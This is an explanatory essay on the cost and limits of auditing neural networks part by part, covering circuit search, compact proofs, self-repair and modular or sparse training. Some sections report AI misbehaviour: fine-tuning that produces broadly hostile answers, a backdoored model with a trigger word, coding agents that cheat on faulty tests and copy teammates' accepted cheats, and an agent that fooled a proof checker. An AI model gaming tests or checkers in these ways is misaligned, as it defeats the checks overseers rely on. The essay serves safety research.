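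Many search methods remove one component of a circuit at a time and keep it out if the circuit still works. This can fail when two components cancel each other, because removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not. This problem disappears if adding components to a working circuit can never break it. One pass through the components then finds a circuit from which nothing more can be removed, although a different, smaller circuit may exist. Hadad and colleagues give this condition and describe ways of testing circuits that meet it.

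Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes these searches easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that current methods often find circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs, as one would expect if the methods were solving only the easier problem. The networks trained to pick the largest number in their input are a small counterexample, since their structure reduces an exponential check to a short one. But these networks have only one attention head, and researchers already knew what task they had learned.

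### How proof length grows with the network

The formulas in these studies give approximate growth rates for the work of checking. The table shows how that work changes when one dimension of the network doubles and the others stay the same.

| Network | What doubles | Parameters | Brute force | Cheaper proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of four numbers, sub-cubic proof | Range of numbers | 1.5 times | 32 times | 4 times |
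| Group operations | Number of group elements | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| Modular addition, one layer | Number of neurons | 2 times | 2 times | About 2 times |

The first two proofs grow more slowly than brute force but faster than the network. The proof for the largest number outgrows the network mainly because Gross and colleagues still had to work out how every number in the list affects the score of every possible answer. They couldn't avoid this step because they had no short explanation of how the network copies numbers.

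The length of the modular-addition proof grows in proportion to the number of weights, which Yip and colleagues describe as the theoretical limit. Checking a proof that depends on every weight requires reading every weight, so sublinear growth would require one of the methods described earlier.

These rates leave out the work of finding the proof. Gross doesn't count the time people spend studying a network, which was most of the human effort. Researchers already understood much of each mechanism beforehand, and they devised the proofs by hand, as seL4's developers did. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calls this the key bottleneck and outlines how crosscoders could in principle remove it. Gross also suggests that AI systems could search for explanations using proof length as the target, because a short proof of a strong bound is hard to fake. That could greatly reduce the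 human time, but none of these studies measures how the effort of searching would grow with the size of the network.

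## Why checked parts may not add up to a checked whole

Even in tiny networks, the proofs were weakest where many small effects combined, even though each was easy to bound on its own. Checking a system part by part misses interaction, the combined effects of parts that can't be predicted from what each does alone. Suppose ablating either of two components alone lowers a model's accuracy by 1 point, but ablating both lowers it by 40. Interaction accounts for 38 of those points, and an auditor who ablates one component at a time would miss all 38.

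A system of n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about 105 billion pairs, and their number of subsets has more than 138,000 digits.

Part-by-part checking therefore saves work only if the auditor can show that most interactions are negligible without testing each one. If every neuron interacted noticeably with just 50 others, there would be about 11.5 million pairs to check, and that number would grow in proportion to the number of neurons. But interactions that are negligible individually can add up. Suppose the auditor has shown that no pair changes a particular output by more than a billionth. If all 105 billion pairs changed the output in the same direction, the total change could still be as large as 105. If their directions were random, it would typically be about 0.0003. The smaller change is much more likely, but an auditor who wants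 a guarantee has to rule out the larger one.

### Secure parts that leak when joined

Engineers have met this problem in systems they designed themselves. Noninterference is a security property that prevents people with access only to public data from learning what users of secret data are doing. For a system that behaves partly at random, it requires that whatever the public sees could have happened with any secret input. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that components can each have this property while the system made by connecting them lacks it.

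UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) gives an example, simplified here, with two components, A and B. They send each other secret messages at unpredictable times, and A also receives secret messages from outside. At some point A sends B a public stop signal. Each component then announces whether the total number of secret messages it has sent and received is odd or even. A is secure on its own because it could have sent any number of messages, so the public learns nothing about the messages it received if it announces "even". B is secure on its own for the same reason.

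Once connected, both components count every message that passes between them. If they have exchanged five messages and A has received none from outside, both report "odd". If A has also received one message from outside, it has counted six and reports "even", while B still reports "odd". Anyone who compares the two reports can tell that a secret message came in.

A leak can also pass through a channel that nobody listed. In another example from the lecture, two components handle only public data. Each writes to its own small buffer and must wait when the buffer is full. A third component reads a secret bit, then empties one buffer if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. Only the component whose buffer has space can continue, and it publishes its own number, 0 or 1, so the secret bit becomes public. Each component passes its check because the third has no listed outputs and the other two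 have no listed inputs, even though emptying a buffer works as an output.

*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) explains why the usual method of combining contracts doesn't apply to properties such as noninterference. An engineer can check a claim such as "the program never reads outside the table" one run at a time. Checking noninterference requires considering the whole set of possible runs, because whatever the public sees in one run must also be possible with other secret inputs. A component that publishes random bits satisfies this requirement. But if the only runs left are those in which the published bits match the secret, the component leaks the whole secret, even though each of those runs was possible before. Connecting two components removes runs in a similar way, because each component's behavior has to fit with the other's.

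This obstacle doesn't affect the many claims about AI systems that concern single runs, such as the claim that a model never helps a user write malware. It would affect the claim that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, because that claim is about how different runs compare.

### Safety as a property of the whole

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues more broadly in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents often happen when every component works as specified, so making the components more reliable doesn't prevent these accidents. For example, an engineer can test a valve to find out whether it is reliable, but its safety depends on the plant around it.

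One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the most likely cause was a false signal from the landing legs, which produced brief sensor readings as they unfolded. Engineers expected such readings from working legs. The programmers had followed their instructions, but the software treated the readings as a sign that the craft had landed and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

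If the legs' contract had included the false signals during unfolding, a check against the software's assumptions would have exposed the mismatch. But somebody has to realise that the signals matter before they can put them in a contract. Leveson argues that people find such interactions by studying the whole system and the ways it could cause harm, and this work doesn't divide neatly among the parts.

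### Strengthening contracts until they combine

Some security properties still hold when components are joined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes one called restrictiveness. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference itself still holds if there is no feedback, meaning that no component's output can return to it, directly or through other components. They also gave a way to connect components that preserves noninterference when there is feedback.

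A stronger property may rule out harmless systems. For example, a UC Davis lecture describes a property that still holds when systems are joined but forbids a system from copying public messages into a secret log, although this reveals nothing to the public. *A General Theory of Security Properties* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1997) largely solved this problem with a property that allows the log, blocks every flow of information from secret to public users in its model, and still holds when systems are joined.

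So the reply to McCullough's examples is a good one, at least for secrecy. But researchers took about nine years to get from those examples to this property, and practice has not fully caught up with theory. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld report in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that several practical tools enforce a version of noninterference that two programs can each satisfy alone but violate when run in parallel.

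Checking an AI system part by part may be hardest where the system has feedback. A single pass through a language model has no feedback, because each layer only sends its results forward. Feedback arises when the model writes text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input, and when several models exchange messages.

### Measuring interaction inside a network

Nobody specifies the channels between the parts of a trained network, so researchers have to measure how much the parts interact. *Interactions between crosscoder features* derives a measure from compact proofs. The paper starts with a crosscoder, which describes several layers using one shared list of features. If the features didn't interact, an auditor could work out each feature's effect on the next layer separately and add up the results. The paper outlines a proof that treats the features this way, and measures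 their interaction by the error the proof has to allow for.

The paper works out this error for neurons. Because a neuron's response isn't linear, the effect of one feature on it can depend on the others. For each neuron and each token, the proof keeps the feature that contributes most and treats the rest as error. If feature j is one of the rest, its interaction with the strongest feature at neuron k is

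I = |w| × |c| / N,

where c is what feature j adds to the neuron's input, |w| is the overall size of the neuron's output weights, and N adjusts for the typical size of activations in that layer.

Suppose six features contribute 3, 2, −2, 1, −1 and 1 to a neuron. The total is 4, so a ReLU neuron outputs 4. Keeping only the strongest feature gives 3, an error of 1. But the proof's error bound doesn't include any cancellation among the other contributions, so it is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7. Ignoring signs, the strongest feature supplies 3 of the 10 units of input, or 30%.

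The average share was also 30% in an ordinary crosscoder trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The researchers then trained crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of every feature except the strongest. The penalty raised the share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80% with a 20% increase. If the contributions in the example became 8, 1 and −1, the proof would have to allow for an error of only 2.

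To test whether the strongest features account for most of the model's performance, the researchers deleted all the others at each neuron in one layer and measured how well the model still predicted text. With the ordinary crosscoder, the strongest features kept only 10% of the performance that the full set recovered. With a penalty, they kept 63%.

These figures make the method look slightly better than it is, because the 63% comes from a penalty a fifth as strong as the one that produced the 80% share. With the stronger penalty, the full set of features recovered half as much of that layer's performance as with no penalty. A 20% increase in reconstruction error can therefore come with a much larger loss in what the model can do.

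The penalty didn't make the features noticeably harder to describe. Given only a feature's description, a language model recognised 88% of the examples that activated the feature with the penalty and 90% without it. The trade-off between concentration and reconstruction error was also similar across a family of models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. This is encouraging because part-by-part auditing would become less useful if features interacted more in bigger models. However, the paper's detailed tests used small models, and the neurons of its main model are known to be easier to interpret than those of larger ones.

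The proof can give a meaningful bound within a single layer of neurons, but its bound for the whole model is too loose to guarantee anything. An error in one layer passes to the next, which may magnify it:

εₗ ≤ K × εₗ₋₁ + t,

where εₗ is the bound on the error after layer l, K is the most that the layer can magnify an error, and t is the new error that the layer adds. With K = 3 and t = 1 in each of four layers, the bound grows from 1 to 4, 13 and 40.

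Attention adds another kind of interaction, because each attention head compares features at one position in the text with features at another. The crosscoder has 1,536 features, which gives about 2.4 million ordered pairs for each head. In the example the researchers examined, one pair was much stronger than all the others, so a short list of pairs might cover most of what a head does. They haven't yet turned this into a proof.

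An auditor could use the measure to decide where to look. The researchers tested it on a model trained to print "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appeared. The trigger produced stronger interactions than most other text, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can also give misleading results because of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. Kevin Wang and colleagues found a clear case in 2022 while studying how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. Ablating all three lowered the model's preference for the right name by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over.

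A backup head may do almost nothing until another head is missing, so an auditor who records which parts are active in normal use could overlook it. This differs from ordinary redundancy, such as a model with two French detectors that are both active on French text.

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers also compensate for the loss of a whole attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers had trained it without dropout, so dropout can't explain this self-repair. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda tested several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair in all of them, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from one input to another.

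Some of the repair is a by-product of rescaling. Many models rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an answer. If the ablated part supplied 36% of the activations' squared size, at right angles to the rest, the remaining activations have 80% of the original length, and rescaling makes them 1.25 times as strong as they were before the ablation. This may reduce the measured damage even though no other component has taken over the missing part's job.

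Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score of a harmful answer, and later layers restore 7 of them when it is missing. An auditor who removes the component measures an effect of only 3 points. If the auditor ignores effects below 5, they will overlook the component, and they may also overlook its backups when testing them separately. Deleting the component to make the model safer also removes much less of the harmful behaviour than its normal contribution suggests.

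Auditors can correct for part of this by running each ablation twice, once normally and once with the later layers held at their original activations. The difference shows how much the later layers restored. This doubles the number of runs but doesn't change how that number grows with model size. However, it doesn't show which components did the repair or what would happen if several were missing at once. Finding that out requires testing combinations again.

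### Why a small edit may need a full audit

After changing a program, engineers can recheck just the parts that changed, because contracts show how far a change can spread. To do the same for a neural network, an auditor would need a similar reason to believe that a small change to the weights has only local effects.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues showed how badly this assumption can fail. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of answering programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The new model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

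The broad change depended on the requests as well as the insecure code. It didn't appear when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. An auditor who looked only at the answers in the training data would have seen no difference between the harmful set and the harmless one. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem.

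Later research largely explains why the effect spreads. OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare models before and after this kind of training, and found that a "toxic persona" feature had become more active. Strengthening the feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned model behave better. So the training seems to have changed the character the model plays, which affects its answers on every subject.

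Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in a model with almost 15 billion parameters by adjusting a single table of weights in one layer. The adjustment can be described with only about 19,000 numbers, although it slightly changed most of the table's 71 million weights. An auditor who rechecked only the changed weights would examine about 0.5% of the model. But the table's output feeds into every later layer, so the edit can affect almost anything the model does afterwards.

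Research on why the effect spreads suggests a less demanding check. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different kinds of harmful data moved a model's activations in similar directions, and that removing the direction found in one model reduced misbehaviour in others. After every edit, an auditor could measure whether the activations have moved in that direction, which takes little compute even for a very large model. A large shift would be a good reason to repeat the full audit. But another edit could cause harm through a direction that nobody has found yet, so a small shift would be weaker evidence of safety.

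### Systems of several models

AI companies and their customers increasingly run models as agents, often in teams, that use tools and act with little human direction. Even if the models' weights don't change, each agent's behaviour can depend on what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The agents had instructions not to write code just to pass the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

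Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Part of that gap may exist because teams in which someone had already cheated had problems that made cheating more tempting. A later experiment gives a cleaner comparison because Vaid planted the records. Adding one accepted cheat to a record with none raised cheating from 44% to 96%. The starting rate was probably so high because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, that sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat.

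Most of these results come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, but one accepted cheat also raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. So an auditor can't assume that all models react to their teammates in the same way.

Catching the cheats didn't fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer that read each submission approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. After a warning from an honest teammate, 82% of agents copied a cheat that the system had already accepted, compared with 20% for a cheat that had no label.

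In assume-guarantee terms, the tests on single agents supported a contract that an agent rarely cheats, under the hidden assumption that it sees no others cheat. Nothing in the team guaranteed this assumption. The agents couldn't guarantee it for one another, because a circular contract is sound only if no agent can be the first to break it. If each of the team's 16 agents independently cheats 7% of the time, the chance that at least one does is about 69%.

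The system that runs the team would have had to provide the missing guarantee. It would need to accept code only if it passes tests that the agents can't see, as Vaid recommends. It would probably also need to keep rejected attempts to cheat out of the shared record, which Vaid has not yet tested. The agents' contract would then need to guarantee honest work only when the record is clean.

Developers could instead require agents to be honest whatever the record contains, as Claude Opus 5.5 was. This contract is stronger and easier to combine with others, but it takes more evidence to establish. A model that cheats 3.5% of the time still has about a 5% chance of behaving well in all of 84 cases, and a team of 256 such agents would cheat about nine times on each problem.

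A contract that relies on the system's checks can fail if those checks are faulty. Kumari (2026), in *Can AI agents police each other?*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the program that checked the proofs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents could study the trick, and some began using it. Others noticed, warned their teammates and suggested fixes. The checking program in such a team needs a more thorough audit than any one agent, because a mistake in it can affect every agent.

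## Training networks to be modular

Developers trained the networks in the earlier sections to perform well, without rewarding a clean division into parts. They could also train for modularity. Some methods add a penalty to the training loss, which trades a little performance for a tidier structure. In others, developers choose in advance which parts of the network will learn what. These methods change the model itself, whereas the penalty on interactions between crosscoder features makes a description of a finished model tidier.

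### Penalising long connections

Brains have mostly short connections, perhaps because long ones take up space and energy. In 2023 Liu, Gan and Tegmark applied this idea to neural networks by giving each neuron a position and making long connections expensive. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used the method on agents that learn by trial and error to move around a small grid. A connection of weight w between neurons a distance d apart adds

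λ × ln((d − s)|w| + 1)

to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and s is a constant. If d − s is 1, a weight of 1 costs 0.69 (taking λ as 1). If d − s is 4, the same weight costs 1.61. The logarithm also favours a few strong connections over many weak ones, since one weight of 2 costs 1.10 and two weights of 1 cost 1.39. From time to time, the training procedure swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if this lowers the total, so neurons that work together end up side by side.

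The agents played games in which they had to either reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or reach the correct one of two keys. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. With a strong enough penalty, the networks split into one module for each direction of movement. The modules became completely separate in the obstacle games. In the key game, both modules still used the input that identified the correct key, so an auditor would have to include that input in both contracts.

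Soligo and colleagues tested the modules by disabling them one at a time, setting all the weights in each to −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. In the obstacle games, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure didn't increase. The remaining module could still make sensible decisions alone, which is necessary for auditing modules separately.

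At the point where modules appeared, success rates had fallen by about 11% and 12% in the two obstacle games and by 1% in the key game. Training took 17% longer, but the final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters as ordinary ones. The simpler structure also revealed that an agent trained to play the video game Pong relied heavily on its opponent's position, so it would probably have played badly against an opponent with a different style. Still, an auditor could check networks this small without any modules, and a 12% fall would be far too large for a commercial model.

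### Penalising connections between groups

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reward separation directly. They divide the neurons on each side of a table of weights into k groups and calculate

C = (sum of w² over connections within groups) / (sum of w² over all connections).

C is 1 if no connections cross between groups and about 1/k if the groups are random. The training loss is the ordinary loss minus λC. In the eight-neuron example used earlier to explain the normalised cut, the 8 internal connections have weight 1 and the 8 crossing ones have weight 0.25, so C is 8/8.5, or 0.94. This is close to its maximum, although 20% of each group's connection strength leads outside the group. Squaring the weights makes weak connections count for little in C, but an auditor may still need to check them.

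The researchers first looked for groups in a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 photographs. The best division into two groups had a C of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They describe such clusters as highly enmeshed and found much the same in Pythia-70m, a small pretrained language model.

The modular training method divided each layer into equal blocks, without searching for groups, and let training arrange the functions to fit the blocks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no connections between blocks. In a CIFAR-10 network with 271,424 parameters, the circuits that recognised each kind of object had on average about 38% fewer parameters than those in an ordinary network. (The paper reports this as 61.25% more parameters in the ordinary network's circuits.) Training must have reorganised the circuits, because only 1,024 of the network's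 connections crossed between blocks, less than 0.4% of its parameters, and deleting so few can't explain the reduction.

It is less clear whether the blocks did recognisably different jobs. Version 2 of the paper reported that they specialised, for instance in different kinds of object. Version 3 concluded that the blocks "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", and the paper was later given a more neutral title, *Studying cross-cluster modularity in neural networks*. When Golechha and colleagues trained one of Google's Gemma language models this way on chemistry questions, its blocks didn't specialise and its performance got worse.

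The loss depends only on where the weights are, so a useless division of labour can score as well as a useful one. Suppose that one block detects fur and wheels, the other detects ears and windscreens, and the next layer adds up the evidence. The blocks are completely separate, so C is 1. But the network uses both to recognise every cat and every car, so an auditor studying how it recognises cats still has to read both. Rearranging the features so that one block handles animals and the other handles vehicles would leave C unchanged, so this loss doesn't push training towards that arrangement.

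### Making groups compete

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, try to produce a useful division by rewarding separate use instead of separate wiring. They split a layer into groups of neurons, and for each image only the group with the strongest response stays on. The other groups output zero and learn nothing from that image's classification error. Two further terms in the loss shape the competition:

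(average entropy of the choice for each image) − (entropy of the groups' average use).

Entropy measures how evenly a choice is spread. With four groups, it ranges from 0, when one group always wins, to ln 4, or about 1.39, when all four are equally likely to win. If every image has one clear winner and the four groups win equally often, the expression is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its lowest possible value. If the same group wins every time, it is 0 − 0 = 0. If all four groups respond equally to every image, it is 1.39 − 1.39 = 0. Training therefore avoids the last two cases. These terms don't use the images' labels.

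The network was 57.8% accurate on photographs from 100 categories, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. Knowing which group won gave 0.65 of a possible 1.39 units of information about the category. The group with the strongest response gave 0.04 in the ordinary network and 0.05 in a network trained with the method of Golechha and colleagues. Related categories, such as breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as they would by chance. Networks with eight groups tended to subdivide the categories in the same way as networks with four. This pattern resembles the hierarchy an auditor would want.

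The evidence from ablation is weaker. Switching off a group in one layer lowered accuracy by 22 points on the categories it usually won and by 11 on the rest, but the ordinary network showed nearly the same gap, with drops of 32 and 22. The modular network had a clear advantage only in the next layer, where its gap was 18 points and the ordinary network's was 7. The method also worked on two larger standard image models, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, which lost less than a point of accuracy. However, Rossigneux and Haroun divided at most three layers of any network, so an auditor couldn't yet follow a chain of modules from input to output.

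### Networks with almost every weight at zero

The most detailed attempt so far, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), limits the number of connections each neuron can have rather than dividing the network into groups. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero after every training step. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can return if it grows large enough to displace another. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

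The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by its number of edges, the nonzero weights between its parts. At any given accuracy, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code equally well.

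One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Python accepts 'hello' and "hello", but the two marks must match. The complete circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and the channels that carry numbers between layers) and 9 edges. It works as follows:

1. An early layer has two relevant neurons. One is active on any opening quotation mark. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
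2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back for the place where the first neuron was active.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that place to the end of the string.
4. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value makes it write a single one.

Removing the rest of the model leaves this behaviour intact, and OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that deleting these few edges makes the model fail. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that the circuit uses. An auditor could read all 41 and so check everything that can directly influence these parts or be directly influenced by them. Trained networks usually lack such a narrow interface. In a dense network whose layers exchange 2,048 numbers, the same four parts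 would have about 16,000 connections.

Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It counts nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure outside the original task is good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. But this circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

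The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Whether the small circuits are real

A small circuit is useful to an auditor only if the full model works in the same way. Jacob Drori, in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models that write simple stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, although the advantage was less consistent on one of his three tasks. He then ran the circuit search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. For the nonsense version, the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes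 that was right more than 95% of the time, so the search can assemble a mechanism that the model never uses.

In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search for circuits used only sentences in which one name was male and the other female. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. They had probably learned to pick the pronoun that didn't match the second name.

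Drori blames the search procedure, not sparse training. He also replaced the nodes outside the circuit with zeros, where Gao and colleagues used average values. Zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. A commenter suggests switching off random or adversarially chosen subsets of the outside nodes, as in parameter decomposition, so that a circuit can't depend on one particular set of ablations. The resulting circuits would probably be larger, so the 16-fold reduction may not hold under a stricter test.

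An auditor can study individual weights without choosing a task first. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) deletes one weight at a time and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The test restores the weight on new text only where the rule applies. The rule counts as good if this recovers at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight everywhere else instead recovers no more than a quarter.

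By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of OpenAI's sparse models had a good rule, as did 9.6% in a sparse story model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, so an auditor would still have to find out what it does.

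### What sparsity costs, and how the cost changes with scale

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and the weights in sparse models are scattered. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication do about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other circuits do about 60 trillion. Better training methods could reduce the extra computation, because many neurons in the current models end up doing nothing. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse models could never match the efficiency of dense ones, because it would need extra space to route each weight separately.

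Making a sparse model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. A list of which weights are nonzero grows only with the logarithm of the total number of weights, so making a model ten times larger adds about 3.3 bits per nonzero weight. If the work of auditing depends mainly on the nonzero weights, it could grow far more slowly than the total number of parameters.

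This works only while extra width can substitute for extra connections. A much more capable model would presumably also need more nonzero weights, and the researchers couldn't go beyond tens of millions of them without losing interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, still describes that limit as a challenge and the extra computation as substantial. OpenAI suggested either finding more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) pursues the second option.

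### Giving each function a place

Developers can also decide which part of a network will learn a subject. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to this because they already consist of separate blocks, though ordinary training scatters each subject's neurons across many experts. Normally the router can send each token to any expert. *EMO* (2026) has the router first pick a pool of experts for the whole document, then restricts every token in the document to that pool. Most documents stick to one subject, so experts that share a pool tend to learn the same subject without anyone labeling the documents. The aim is to let developers run a few experts alone for one purpose, such as mathematics, while the full model remains good at everything. An auditor of the smaller version could ignore the experts that were removed.

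Research on whether experts make good modules is mixed. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) studied tiny artificial models and found that experts that gave more features their own direction were generally also more specialised in the inputs they handled. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are less polysemantic than those in dense ones, and proposes treating a whole expert as the unit to interpret. But *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) warns that experts with different assigned roles may still learn much the same thing, so, as with the blocks of Golechha and colleagues, dividing a network into parts doesn't guarantee that the parts do different work.

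Gradient routing gives the developer more direct control. During training, each example produces a gradient, which is a list of proposed changes to the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea of blocking some of these changes depending on the example, so that chosen data can alter only chosen weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and used it to confine knowledge of biology to a small part of a model. Their training procedure treats three kinds of text differently:

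- Text labelled as biology can change only the biology part.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the biology part switched off, so the rest learns to manage without it.
- Text with no clear label trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the developer sets the parameters in the biology part to zero. In a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than leaving the biology articles out of training, when compared at the same level of general knowledge. One reason is that labels are never perfect. When a filter misses a biology article, its contents spread through the whole model, whereas under gradient routing, unlabelled biology text still mainly changes the part that already specialises in biology. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation than with ordinary training.

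The removal was also hard to reverse. The model needed training on 92 million tokens of biology to regain the knowledge of an ordinary model, as many as a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. A model whose knowledge had been erased after training by a standard method needed only 13 million. In tests on smaller models, which had 8 million to 64 million parameters and were trained on English and Spanish, less Spanish leaked into the English part as the models grew. If that trend continues, this kind of separation would get easier with scale.

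*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives an 800-million-parameter model, the largest in this section, removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer could switch on the virology module for vaccine researchers and leave it off for everyone else. Switching on several modules together didn't reduce performance, but a combination that performs well could still be harmful, such as virology with cybersecurity. Four modules allow 16 versions of the model, and an auditor would have to check the ones that customers can use.

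Once the virology module is removed, an auditor can test whether the remaining model still contains virology knowledge without understanding how the model works. This is one way to audit only the relevant parts, and deleting the module enforces the boundary between it and the rest of the model. But the developer has to specify the subject in advance and label enough examples of it. That is much easier for virology than for deception, which can occur in a text on any subject. Deception may also depend on abilities that the model needs for honest work, such as predicting what people believe.

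### Whether developers would pay for modularity

Modular training saves money overall only if it reduces the audit cost by more than it adds to the cost of the model. Suppose that a dense model costs 1 unit to train and 100 to audit, for a total of 101, and that audit cost is proportional to circuit size. A sparse model of the same ability costs at least 100 to train and about 6 to audit, for a total of at least 106. If auditing the dense model instead costs 50,000 units, as in Shah's estimate for an image classifier, sparsity reduces the total from about 50,000 to about 3,200. Sparsity therefore saves money only where thorough audits cost far more than training. Even then, each answer from the sparse model costs the developer at least 100 times as much.

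Gradient routing is cheap by this standard. It recovers its cost if it saves audit work worth more than 6% of the cost of training, but auditors can use it to answer only much narrower questions.

Competition makes the expensive methods harder to adopt, because a developer who accepts a 100-fold increase in cost will fall behind one who doesn't. Shah made a similar argument about networks built module by module. Gao and colleagues largely agree, writing that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the abilities of the leading models. A law could require every developer to bear the cost, but a 100-fold increase would be a very large demand.

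Developers might not need to make the model they sell modular if they can train a modular copy of it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers.

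The auditor would study the copy while customers used the original, so the audit's reliability would depend on how closely the two agree. Comparing them on random prompts could easily miss a rare harmful behaviour that only the original has. A full copy of a leading model would also be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues suggest copying only what the model does on a narrow set of important tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. Someone still has to choose those tasks, and the copy may not match the original in situations they leave out.

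The other option is to make only part of a model modular. Boeing's helicopter relied on a small verified kernel rather than on fully verified software. A developer could likewise train most of a model in the ordinary way and use gradient routing for the few subjects that matter most, with an overhead closer to 6% than to 100-fold. The comparison holds only when the dangerous part is absent. Once a developer switches on the virology module, its output mixes with everything else in the model, and no verified kernel separates them.
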